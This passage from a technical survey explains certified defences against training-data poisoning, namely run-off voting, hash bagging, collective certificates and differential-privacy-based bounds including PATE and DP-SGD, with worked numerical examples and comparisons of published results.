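*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores in a second round of voting. In the first round, every model votes for its top class, and the two classes with the most votes advance. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, and the majority decides. The method requires no additional training because it only changes how the existing models' outputs are combined.

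Suppose the 8 remaining models all vote for bird, and 6 of them score cat above dog. Cat wins the second round by 36 to 14. The lead is now 22 votes instead of 18, so 11 insertions can't reverse the second round, where DPA's radius was 9. (Cat comes before dog and bird in the class numbering and wins ties against both.)

That is only part of the certificate, because the attacker can interfere with two rounds in more ways than with one. Rezaei and colleagues divide these ways into two cases.

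In the first case, cat never reaches the second round. The attacker has to push two other classes past it in the first. Each captured model can move from cat to one of the two rivals, which shrinks cat's lead over that rival by two and over the other by one. If g1 and g2 are the leads that the attacker must eliminate, the smallest number of captured models satisfies

N(g1, g2) = 1 + min( N(g1 − 1, g2 − 2), N(g1 − 2, g2 − 1) )

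as long as both leads are at least 2. Once either is 1 or less, N is half the larger lead, rounded up. A program fills in a table of these values and takes the minimum over all pairs of rivals. In the example, dog and bird need leads of 19 and 23 (counting the ties that cat wins), and the attacker has to capture 14 models. For instance, 5 models could switch from cat to dog and 9 from cat to bird, which leaves cat with 16 votes and the other two classes with 17 each.

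In the second case, cat reaches the second round and loses to a challenger. The challenger has to beat cat head to head and, unless it is already the runner-up, must first overtake the runner-up in the first round. The attacker has to change at least as many models as the harder step requires. Dog is already second, so it needs only the 12 models that reverse the 36-to-14 result. Bird needs 3 models to overtake dog. If 10 of the 12 dog models score cat above bird, bird needs 16 to beat cat, so the attacker has to change at least 16.

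The attacker's easiest option requires 12 models, so the certified radius is 11. Using the larger of the two requirements for a challenger is slightly pessimistic, since an attacker might not be able to use the same insertions to meet both.

The second round can also shrink the radius. If all 8 bird models scored dog above cat, cat would win by only 30 to 20 and the radius would fall from 9 to 5. A model's second choice is less reliable than its first, and Rezaei and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy on clean data. For small numbers of changes, the method sometimes lowers certified accuracy slightly. On GTSRB with 100 partitions, it fell from 46.16% to 46.09% at 5 changes.

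The second round clearly improves on DPA at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions, it raised certified accuracy at 40 changes from 18.99% to 23.16%. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, accuracy at 500 changes rose from 32.42% to 37.15%, and on GTSRB with 100 partitions, accuracy at 20 changes rose from 22.84% to 26.86%. These differences are much larger than the variation between training runs. Over 16 repetitions on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, average certified accuracy at 10 changes was 46.45% for DPA and 49.14% with the second round, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

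### What extra training buys

Rezaei and colleagues also tested a simpler way to use more computation. They train d networks with different random seeds on each DPA partition and average their scores. Each averaged group counts as one voter, so DPA's certificate applies unchanged. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and, for the methods that use more computation, d = 16.

| Method | Networks trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 20 changes |
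|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 22.08% |
| DPA with averaged seeds | 800 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 25.97% |
| Averaged seeds with run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 27.47% |

A second round of voting with the original 50 networks does about as well as Finite Aggregation with 800. In this setting, averaging over seeds also beats overlapping subsets for the same training budget. But with 250 partitions and d = 16, Finite Aggregation is slightly ahead of averaged seeds at 10 and 20 changes, and the two are practically equal at 40.

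Rezaei and colleagues needed about 3 hours on one graphics processor to train the models for DPA with 250 partitions on CIFAR-10, but 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

Their headline improvement is much bigger than anything in the table. With k = 50 and d = 32, averaged seeds with a run-off certified 47.61% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, almost 28 points more than Finite Aggregation. The run-off added little, since averaged seeds alone reached 46.95%. The jump from d = 16 is also hard to explain, because doubling the seeds to 32 raised certified accuracy at 20 changes by 21 points in this one setting but changed it by less than a point on GTSRB. It would be sensible to treat the 47.61% figure with caution until someone reproduces it.

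### Hash bagging

In DPA, the size of the parts determines the number of models, so dividing 50,000 images into parts of 500 allows only 100 models. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction with hash bagging. One hash function divides the training set into 100 disjoint subsets, a second divides the same set into another 100, and so on until the defender has enough models. An inserted example reaches one subset for each hash function. With a single hash function, hash bagging is the same as DPA.

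The additional models do not raise the certificate. One insertion now reaches two models out of 200 instead of one out of 100, and Chen and colleagues found that the number of certified predictions peaks at DPA's own setting, where each example appears exactly once. Finite Aggregation also shares examples between models, but it does raise the certificate because it gives the attacker less freedom. In hash bagging, an attacker can look for an example whose first hash points to one model and whose second hash points to any other, so every insertion can reach two models that voted for the winning class. Finite Aggregation has only one hash, and a fixed spreading rule determines the other models that receive the example.

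Hash bagging does much better than ordinary random subsampling when the attacker knows the subsamples. With 50 models each trained on 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, an image appears in one random subsample on average, but about twenty images appear in six or more by chance. An attacker who alters five of those can affect more than half of the models, so Chen and colleagues certify no test images for random subsampling once the attacker may alter five images. Hash bagging still certifies 47.05% of the test images, even though five alterations count as ten changes for it.

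The bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers all possible subsamples, so it doesn't depend on a lucky draw. Chen and colleagues conclude that this probabilistic certificate is the weakest of those they tested, but some of their own results contradict this. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 50 models and a budget of five, it certifies 65.57% of test images as correct, while their exact calculation for the fixed random subsamples certifies none. Hash bagging certifies 86.35%.

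### Collective certificates

Chen and colleagues also bound the effect of a single poisoned training set on predictions across the whole test set, instead of letting the attacker choose a different one for each test input.

Their smallest example has three models, three test inputs and an attacker who can control one model. Each input gets two votes for the winning class and one against, and a different model casts the vote against each time. No prediction can be certified on its own, because the attacker could control one of the two models that support it. But each model is already outvoted on one input, so controlling that model cannot change the prediction there. At least one of the three predictions therefore survives any attack, although which one is not known in advance.

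For a real ensemble, the defender finds the worst case by integer programming, which is optimisation over whole-number variables. Each base model has a variable that is 1 if the attacker controls the model and 0 if not. With DPA's subsets, r insertions can set at most r variables to 1. For each test input, the program moves the captured models' votes from the original winner to a rival. It then finds the choice of captured models that changes the most predictions. The certificate is the number of test inputs minus that maximum number of changes.

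Like DPA's radius, the result is exact if the defender knows nothing about how the base models learn. Summing over only the correctly classified inputs gives a collective version of certified accuracy.

Solving the program exactly is infeasible for large problems, so Chen and colleagues first drop the inputs whose lead is too large for the attacker to overcome. They then divide the rest into blocks and let the attacker use the full budget on every block. This can only overstate the damage, so the certificate remains valid. Blocks of one input give the individual certificates, and larger blocks give stronger results if the solver has time to finish. In their tests, the best block size grew with the attacker's budget.

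For two data sets that each have two classes, the solver found the exact answer within about 100 seconds. On Electricity, where a model predicts whether a price goes up or down, 20 models trained on separate parts leave 142 of 10,000 predictions each vulnerable to a single insertion, but one poisoned training set can change at most 85 of them at once.

On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, DPA's individual certificates gave a certified accuracy of 58.64% at 5 changes and 47.05% at 10. The collective certificate raised these to 61.47% and 51.13%. An attacker with five insertions can therefore spoil at most about 850 correct predictions, whereas the individual certificates give a bound of about 1,130. With 100 models, certified accuracy at 20 changes rose from 30.08% to 33.38%. On Fashion-MNIST with 50 models, it rose less, from 86.35% to 87.16% at 5 changes.

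A calculation in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* supports the same conclusion for a single change. With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, DPA certifies 67.85% of the test images individually and at least 68.79% collectively.

These gains are comparable to those from Finite Aggregation and require no additional training. Chen and colleagues allowed the solver two seconds for each prediction that the attacker could change, or at most about five and a half hours for 10,000 test images. A defender can also combine the collective calculation with Finite Aggregation, since the calculation needs only the votes and a limit on which models each insertion can affect.

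The collective certificate, however, bounds only the total damage to a known batch of inputs, such as the emails that a filter sorts in one day. It suits an operator who cares about the batch as a whole, but it guarantees no individual decision because it doesn't identify the predictions that survive. The defender also has to recompute the bound for every new batch.

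## How does differential privacy limit the influence of inserted points?

Differential privacy limits how much an inserted example can change the probability of each possible training result, whereas partition voting limits how many models the example can affect. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed differential privacy as a privacy standard, under which anyone who sees the output of a computation learns very little about whether a particular person's record was in the data. The same property makes the output hard to poison with a few records, because it barely depends on any single one.

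### One added or removed example

The definition applies to training methods that use randomness, usually noise added at some stage. Let M(D) be the model that such a method produces from the training set D, and let E be any set of possible models, such as all those that label a given image "cat". The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

for every set E and every two training sets D and D′ that differ by one added or removed example. With δ = 0, known as pure differential privacy, one example can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 2,981 for ε = 8. The second parameter, δ, is a small extra probability that escapes the factor.

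Several methods provide the guarantee. Output perturbation trains a model normally and then adds random noise to its parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises. For neural networks the usual method is DP-SGD, which adds noise during gradient descent.

Some researchers define the guarantee for replacing one example instead of adding or removing one, and that version does not cover insertions. For example, a method that only reveals whether the training set has an even number of examples satisfies the replacement version perfectly, because replacing an example doesn't change the count, even though inserting a single example always changes the method's output.

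### Group privacy

Inserting r examples changes the clean training set D₀ one step at a time, to D₁ with one insertion and so on up to D_r. With δ = 0, each step multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, so r insertions multiply it by at most e^(rε).

With δ above zero, each step also adds δ, and the later steps multiply what the earlier ones added. The total is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((r−1)ε)), which gives

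Pr[M(D₀) ∈ E] ≤ e^(rε) · Pr[M(D_r) ∈ E] + δ_r, where δ_r = δ(e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This weaker limit is group privacy. It holds in both directions, because every step does.

### The certificate for pure epsilon

Let p1 be the probability that a model trained on the clean set gives the test input its most likely label, and p2 the probability of the runner-up. The randomness here is the randomness of training. After r insertions, p1 has fallen to e^(−rε) · p1 at worst and p2 has risen to e^(rε) · p2 at worst. The top class therefore stays on top if

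r < ln(p1/p2) / (2ε).

Checking the runner-up is enough, as in bagging.

Suppose p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.05. The ratio p1/p2 is 18, and its natural logarithm is 2.89. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives 14.45, so the certified radius is 14. At ε = 1 it gives 1.45, so the radius is 1. At ε = 8 it gives 0.18, so the defender can't certify even one insertion. To certify 500 insertions with the same probabilities, the defender would need ε below 0.0029.

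The same definition sometimes gives a better answer. Applied to the event that the model does *not* choose the top class, it limits the probability of that event to e^(rε) · (1 − p1). The top class then stays on top if

r < ln(1 / (1 − p1 + p2)) / ε.

In the example, this raises the radius at ε = 0.1 from 14 to 18 and leaves the other two radii at 1 and 0. The first formula is better when many classes share the remaining probability. With p1 = 0.5 and p2 = 0.01 at ε = 0.1, it gives a radius of 19, while the second gives 6. A defender can use whichever radius is larger.

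### Adding delta

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, put the group-privacy form with δ into the first argument. The top class keeps at least e^(−rε)(p1 − δ_r), the runner-up gets at most e^(rε)p2 + δ_r, and solving for r gives

r < (1/(2ε)) · ln[ (p1(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p2(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

With δ = 0 this is the earlier formula. In the example at ε = 0.1, a δ of 10⁻⁵ leaves the radius at 14, while a δ of 0.0029 lowers it to 12.

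More importantly, a positive δ caps the certified radius. Under pure differential privacy, the radius grows without limit as the runner-up's probability approaches zero. By contrast, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula certifies at most 46 insertions, even if every possible training run gives the same label. The bound on the probability of missing the top class raises this cap to 85.

Xie and colleagues use these formulas for federated learning, in which many users train on their own data and a server averages their updates. The server clips each user's update to a fixed size and adds noise to the sum, so the guarantee covers adding or removing a whole user. A malicious user then counts as one change, however many examples that user inserts. They prove the same certificate for individual examples when the privacy guarantee covers those instead.

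In an experiment with 200 simulated users learning to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, the best ε was about 0.63, which gave 97% clean accuracy and a certificate against about 4 malicious users. With δ set to 0.0029, the formula cannot exceed 4.5 at that ε, so better models would not have helped much. Smaller values of ε did worse because the added noise made the models less sure of the right class, and larger values did worse because ε is in the formula's denominator. On the harder task of telling airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, the largest certified number came at ε of about 0.15. The certificates also shrank when the users' data differed more, which lowers the accuracy of the averaged model.

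Xie and colleagues average the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes. The proof still works because the average of a score between 0 and 1 is the sum, over all thresholds, of the probability that the score exceeds the threshold, and differential privacy limits how much inserted points can change each of those probabilities.

### Limiting what the attacker gains

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the same threshold argument to bound the success of any attack. The attacker can add, delete or modify up to r examples. The attacker knows the clean training set, the learning method and the noise distribution, but not the noise values the defender draws.

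The attacker's aim is a cost function C that depends only on the trained model, and a lower cost is a better attack. It could be the distance from a model that the attacker wants, or the loss on a set of target inputs with the attacker's chosen labels. Let J(D) be the expected cost over the noise when training on D. For a pure ε-private learner and any poisoned set D′,

- J(D′) ≥ e^(−rε) · J(D) if the cost is never negative,
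- J(D′) ≥ e^(rε) · J(D) if the cost is never positive.

At ε = 0.1, the attacker must therefore change at least 7 examples to halve a non-negative cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth. At ε = 1, these minimums fall to 1 and 3.

Under the pure bound, the expected cost can never reach zero. It can when δ is above zero, and Ma and colleagues must then also assume that the cost has a maximum, because an event of probability δ could otherwise contribute an unlimited amount. If the clean cost is half the maximum, the bound falls to zero after 86 changes at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

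They also built attacks against privately trained logistic and ridge regression, choosing which points to alter and then moving them by gradient descent. In one test on 317 two-dimensional points at ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to make training produce a particular model. The attacker's expected cost was 3.43 after altering ten points and 1.20 after altering all of them. In another test, on medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients at the same ε, the attack pushed a small cluster of abnormal cases towards the label "normal".

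Ma and colleagues found that their attacks consistently achieved less than the theorem allows. They suggest that the bound may be loose because it doesn't account for how the learner works, or that their attacks may be too weak. The first explanation seems likely at the larger budgets they tried. With 100 changes at ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that a non-negative cost stays above about 0.005% of its clean value, which is hardly a restriction. For small budgets, the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

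### A vote over many models, or one model

The certificates above concern the probabilities p1 and p2 over all the models that training might produce, so they guarantee the label that most training runs would give. A defender who trains one private model deploys only one sample from that distribution, which may give a different label.

In the running example, 10% of clean training runs give a label other than the top one. At ε = 0.1, five insertions can raise that to at most 16.5%, and 18 insertions to at most 60.5%. The certificate still holds at 18 because the top label keeps at least 39.5%, while the runner-up can have at most 30.2%. But a single model may then be more likely than not to give a label other than the top one. For one deployed model, the defender can therefore guarantee only an upper limit on the probability of this happening, and that limit rises with every insertion.

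To use the certified prediction, the defender has to estimate the probabilities by training many models on the same data. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each certified-accuracy result. As with bagging, the estimates hold only with high confidence, which limits the radius. If all 1,000 models agree, a defender who wants 99.9% confidence can conclude only that p1 is above about 0.993. At ε = 1, this bound certifies 2 insertions with the first formula and 4 with the second.

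Releasing all 1,000 models multiplies the total ε by 1,000 under the simplest accounting, since each one reveals a little more about the data. This weaker privacy doesn't affect the certificate, because p1 and p2 describe one training run and the formula uses the ε of one run.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificate for changed labels has the same structure. They treat training followed by prediction as one function of the training set, randomise the labels, and certify the majority result. For linear classifiers they bound the vote mathematically instead of by sampling, but nobody can do this for a deep network.

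The noise also has to stay secret. If an attacker learns the noise values before choosing what to insert, training is deterministic from the attacker's point of view, and the definition no longer limits the influence of the inserted points. Partition voting's proof, by contrast, requires fixed seeds and holds even if the attacker knows them all.

### Partition voting as a private mechanism

DPA adds no noise, but its certificate follows from the same inequality. A defender could train k partition models, draw one at random, and return its prediction. The probability of each label is that label's share of the votes. One inserted example changes at most one model, and the defender draws that model with probability 1/k, so the probability of any outcome changes by at most 1/k. This procedure is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 1/k, and for r insertions δ becomes r/k.

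The winner keeps at least p1 − r/k and the runner-up gets at most p2 + r/k, so the prediction holds if

p1 − p2 > 2r/k.

Multiplying by k gives a vote gap of more than 2r, which is the DPA condition except for how ties are treated. For a vote of 30 to 12 with k = 50, the condition holds for r below 9, where the two classes would tie. The defender can count all k votes instead of sampling them, so the certificate is exact.

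This guarantee offers almost no privacy, because the procedure could release a model that has memorised every example in its partition, which would completely expose the data of anyone in that partition. Privacy researchers avoid this by requiring a very small δ, but a defender against poisoning only needs the total probability of a changed outcome to stay below half the gap between the classes' probabilities.

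*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) puts such certificates into one theorem. A method satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once, and its privacy profile δ(ε) gives the smallest δ for each ε. For a given attack size, the top class keeps a probability of at least the maximum, over all ε, of e^(−ε)(p1 − δ(ε)). The probability of not choosing the runner-up is likewise at least the maximum of e^(−ε)(1 − p2 − δ(ε)). If these two bounds add up to more than 1, the top class is still more probable than the runner-up.

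Setting ε = 0 and δ = r/k in the theorem gives the condition above for partition voting. The theorem also allows negative values of ε, which produce the second formula for pure differential privacy. For bagging, let q again be the probability that a subsample misses every insertion. Every outcome then keeps at least a fraction q of its clean probability, so ε = ln(1/q) and δ = 0. With these values, the theorem gives the bagging condition, q·p1 + q(1 − p2) > 1.

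The bagging limit holds in only one direction, because poisoned subsamples can produce models that clean ones never would. The theorem allows one-sided limits, and treating additions and deletions separately gives stronger certificates than a single symmetric guarantee. The framework can also combine private or partitioned training with noise on the test input, which certifies a prediction against an attacker who both inserts training points and alters the input.

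### PATE: partition votes used for privacy

Several years before DPA, *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) used nearly the same ensemble to protect personal data. Its method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), works in three stages.

1. Split the sensitive data into disjoint parts and train one "teacher" model on each.
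2. For an input from a public, unlabelled data set, count the teachers' votes, add random noise to each class's count, and return the class with the highest noisy count.
3. Train a "student" model on the public data with a limited number of these labels, and deploy only the student.

Like DPA's certificate, the privacy guarantee relies on the fact that changing one training point changes at most one vote. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) explains that this is because each point is in only one teacher's data. Papernot and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/γ, which makes each label 2γ-differentially private. A smaller γ means more noise and stronger privacy, although one sentence of their paper states the reverse.

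The noise is necessary because one teacher can decide a close vote, and the label would then reveal something about that teacher's data. DPA adds no noise to close votes and gives them a radius near zero.

Each label given to the student uses up some privacy. With γ = 0.05 and 100 labels, the standard calculation gives a total ε of about 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Papernot and colleagues reduce this to 2.04 for their MNIST student, which reaches 98.00% accuracy, by accounting for the fact that a label uses up much less privacy when nearly all the teachers agree. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the student reaches 90.66% accuracy at ε = 8.19 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

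A defender cannot use the figure of 2.04 in the certificate because it depends on how strongly the teachers agree on the actual data. The group-privacy argument needs a bound that holds for every training set in the sequence from the actual one to the poisoned one, and the teachers may agree less on those. The figure of 5.8 holds for every training set, but it certifies a single insertion only if the student is extremely confident. Either the probabilities of missing the top class and of choosing the runner-up must add up to less than about 0.3%, or the top class must be more than 100,000 times as likely as the runner-up. The raw teacher votes, treated as a DPA ensemble, would certify far more than the student trained on them.

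### Does privacy imply robustness, and the reverse?

Robust statistics studies how to estimate quantities, such as the mean of a population, accurately when someone has corrupted part of the sample. According to *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023), Dwork and Lei were the first to connect this field with differential privacy, in 2009. They observed that private algorithms are also robust to some extent, and gave a general method for turning robust algorithms into private ones.

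Robustness again follows from group privacy. Suppose a pure differentially private estimator with ε = 1 misses its accuracy target with probability one in a million. After 9 samples are corrupted, that probability is at most e⁹ times as large, or about 0.8%. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound rises to about 5.5%, mostly because of the δ term.

*Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) shows when this protects against corruption of a constant fraction of the data, the usual standard in robust statistics. The failure probability and δ must both be exponentially small in the number of samples. With 50,000 samples and ε = 1, tolerating 1% corruption requires a failure probability below e^(−500), or about 10^(−217). The paper notes that optimal private methods for several statistical problems reach such probabilities and are therefore robust without further work. Repeating an ordinary private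 algorithm until it succeeds does not achieve this, because each repetition leaks more about the data.

Asi and colleagues work in the reverse direction, turning a robust algorithm into a private one. For each possible output t, they count the fewest examples someone would have to change to make the robust algorithm return t. The private version returns t at random with probability proportional to e^(−ε·count/2). For a classifier, this count is one more than the largest radius any certificate could prove against a switch to t. If moving a prediction from "cat" to any of nine other classes takes at least 10 changes, then at ε = 1 the private version returns "cat" at least 94% of the time. Privacy researchers had long used a related quantity, local sensitivity, which measures how much an output can change when one record changes. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) notes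 that low local sensitivity throughout a neighbourhood of insertions and deletions is equivalent to robustness.

The conversion preserves accuracy up to a constant factor if the original algorithm tolerates enough corrupted examples. However, finding those counts can be computationally infeasible. In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022), Hopkins and colleagues independently proposed the same conversion and, as Asi and colleagues report, found efficient versions for some problems, including estimating a Gaussian distribution.

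Together the two directions show that, for estimating a single number, the best possible error of an ε-private estimator equals, up to constants, that of an estimator that tolerates about (log n)/ε corrupted samples out of n. With d numbers to estimate, the private error may be about d times larger, so the result is of little use for a neural network with millions of parameters.

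## What do differentially private neural networks certify in practice?

A certificate for a neural network needs a privacy guarantee that covers the whole training run. DP-SGD provides one by limiting how much each example can influence each step of stochastic gradient descent. An ordinary step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and uses it to adjust the network's parameters slightly.

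1. Put each training example into the batch at random, independently of the others, with a small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient separately for each example in the batch. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length C, the clipping norm, down to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Move the parameters against the noisy sum.

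An inserted example can shift the sum by at most C, whatever it contains, and has no effect on batches that don't include it. The noise hides most of the shift. The certificate has to allow for an attacker who tries to make every inserted example push in the same direction at every step.

### The arithmetic of one training run

The main experiments in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* use σ = 3, a clipping norm of 1 and batches of 128 on average. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the sampling rate q is 128/50,000, or 0.00256, and 8 epochs (passes through the data) take 3,125 steps. For settings like these, the noisy random batches behave almost like a Gaussian mechanism with standard deviation σ/q, so the radius can be approximated by hand.

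Each inserted example enters about 8 batches, one per epoch, and contributes at most 1 each time. If all the contributions point in the same direction, r insertions add up to 8r. The noise is independent across the 3,125 steps, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to 3 × √3,125 = 167.7. The attacker can therefore shift the result by at most 8r/167.7, or 0.0477r standard deviations.

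Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the top class has probability p1 on clean data and the runner-up has p2, a shift of m standard deviations leaves the top class with at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − m) and the runner-up with at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p2) + m). The prediction holds if

r < (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)) / (2 × 0.0477).

With p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1, the numerator is 1.2816 + 1.2816, so r must be below 26.9 and the approximate radius is 26. With 26 insertions the top class keeps at least 51.6% of the probability, but with 27 it could fall to 49.7%.

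The exact radius may be slightly lower because the approximation spreads each inserted example's effect evenly over all the steps. The example actually has a large effect in a few batches and is absent from the rest.

Longer training lowers the radius, because the total push from the inserted points grows in proportion to the number of epochs, while the noise grows only with its square root. With the same probabilities, training for 15 epochs would certify about 19 insertions.

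The radius also depends on how the defender draws batches. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians Mechanisms* (Ganesh, 2024) analyses the more common practice of drawing a fixed number of training points for each batch. An inserted point then replaces a clean one, so it can shift the sum by 2C instead of C. This would halve the radius in the example to about 13.

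### What a single epsilon throws away

Software for private training usually reports one ε at a fixed small δ. In the same approximation, this run has ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is a very strict privacy guarantee. The group privacy formula that Xie and colleagues use certifies only 7 insertions from these two numbers. The alternative argument, which bounds the probability of missing the top class, raises this to 10, still well below the radius of 26 that the same training run supports.

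Much of the loss comes from the choice of δ. Privacy researchers want a tiny δ, which requires a larger ε, and group privacy multiplies that ε by the number of insertions. The same run also satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.042 and δ = 0.0051. Few privacy researchers would accept that pair, but applying group privacy to it certifies 24 insertions.

Ganesh also identifies a numerical problem. The usual way to derive a guarantee for a large group at an ordinary δ requires the guarantee for one example at a far smaller δ, which the software may be unable to compute. For 2,000 steps with σ = 1, q = 1/100 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a tool in the TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

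Better accounting doesn't give a weakly private network a useful certificate. If a training run at δ = 10⁻⁵ behaves like a single Gaussian mechanism, it certifies about 4 insertions at the same 90-to-10 split with ε = 1 and none with ε = 8. At ε = 8, the winning class would need about 95% of the probability for the defender to certify even one insertion.

### Keeping the whole curve

The privacy profile gives the smallest δ for every ε, so a defender doesn't have to choose a single (ε, δ) pair. The defender can compute the profile directly for r insertions, without starting from a guarantee for one example.

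For DP-SGD, Ganesh shows that the worst case at each step is a comparison between two one-dimensional distributions. The result is Gaussian noise centered at zero on clean data, and at the number of inserted examples in the batch on poisoned data. That number is random, usually 0 and occasionally 1 or more. For each possible result, the defender computes the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihoods under the two distributions. These logarithms add up over the training steps, so a program can combine the 3,125 steps numerically and compute δ for every ε.

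The certificate then uses whichever ε gives the best bound. This table shows the approximate profile of the worked run for 26 insertions, and the top class's guaranteed minimum probability if it starts at 90%.

| ε | Smallest δ | Guaranteed probability of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.217 | 25.1% |
| 0 | 0.465 | 43.5% |
| −0.82 | 0.673 | 51.6% |
| −2 | 0.874 | 19.5% |

Only the third row certifies the prediction. Neither its negative ε nor its δ of 0.673 would mean anything to someone protecting personal data.

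*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* improves the calculation further by treating additions and removals separately. An attacker who may make R changes can choose any of R + 1 mixtures, from all additions to all removals, and the defender checks each one with its own profile.

A single profile for all mixtures would have to record the largest δ at each ε. The largest δ might come from pure additions at one ε and from pure removals at another, so the combined profile would describe an attacker stronger than any real one. Checking the cases separately avoids this and gives the best possible certificate for a defender who uses only the class probabilities and the noise mechanism of DP-SGD. The gain is probably small in the worked run, because the Gaussian approximation fits that run closely and gives the same profile for additions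 as for removals.

A defender who cares only about insertions needs just the case of R additions to learn whether future insertions could change a prediction, and just the case of R removals to learn whether insertions already in the received data have changed it.

### Rényi certificates and a disputed theorem

An earlier way to keep more of the guarantee uses Rényi divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions. Higher values of its adjustable order α give more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under one distribution than under the other. Rényi divergences add up over training steps, which makes them convenient for DP-SGD.

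Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, build certificates for single predictions on this measure. Their attacker knows the data, the training method and the voting rule, and may add, delete or modify examples. If the divergence of order α between the clean and the poisoned training results is at most ρ, an outcome with probability p on one data set has a probability of at most

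(e^ρ · p)^((α−1)/α)

on the other. For a Gaussian mechanism whose result shifts by m standard deviations, ρ is αm²/2.

In the worked run, 20 insertions shift the result by 0.954 standard deviations. At α = 2.2, the Rényi divergence ρ is 1.00, and a runner-up that starts at 10% can rise to at most 49.2%. With 21 insertions, the bound exceeds 50%. The Rényi certificate therefore gives a radius of about 20, compared with about 26 from the full profile.

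Liu and colleagues report certifying against more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attribute this partly to an improved group-privacy bound for noisy random batches. An appendix of *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* disputes that bound. According to the appendix, the supporting theorem assumes that the gradient sum moves by at most one clipping norm when the data sets differ in up to r examples. Clipping guarantees this only for data sets that differ in one example, since r examples can move the sum by r clipping norms.

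The objection is correct if the appendix describes the theorem accurately. When every batch contains the whole training set, ten insertions can shift the sum ten times as far as one, but the disputed bound gives the same divergence in both cases.

The mistake becomes serious when batches regularly contain several inserted examples, which in the worked run would take several hundred insertions. With 26 insertions, about 6.4% of batches contain an inserted example, and 97% of those contain exactly one. One clipping norm is therefore nearly always the right limit on the shift, and the disputed bound would certify about 20 insertions, roughly as many as a valid Rényi calculation.

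The corrected bound in the appendix is valid but very loose, because it treats every batch that contains any inserted example as if it contained all r of them, which amounts to dividing the noise by r. In the worked run, the certificate holds at order 2 only if the total divergence stays below 0.92. The divergence is 0.32 with 3 insertions and 1.60 with 4, and no other order certifies the fourth insertion, so the corrected bound certifies 3. When the profile-based certificate beats this corrected version, much of the margin therefore comes from the crude correction, not from a weakness of Rényi divergence.

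The published record doesn't settle the dispute. The March 2024 revision of Liu and colleagues' paper repeats the claim of doubled guarantees, but it appeared two years before the objection. Rose and Oprea cite both papers, but in their summary of earlier work they credit Liu and colleagues with improving the group-privacy analysis and do not mention the objection. Until someone recomputes the published radii, it would be sensible to rely more on the small ones than on the large ones.

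### DP-SGD against partition voting

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also compares DP-SGD with DPA, using 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 on MNIST. Both methods start from the same ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet. This helps both a great deal, since each DPA model trains on only 500 CIFAR-10 images and DP-SGD adds noise during training. Neither certificate covers poison in the ImageNet data.

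ResNet-18 normally rescales its internal values using averages over the current batch, so one example can alter the gradients of the others and clipping no longer limits its influence. The private networks instead used averages frozen at their ImageNet values, which gave much better accuracy than the usual replacement for batch averaging in private training.

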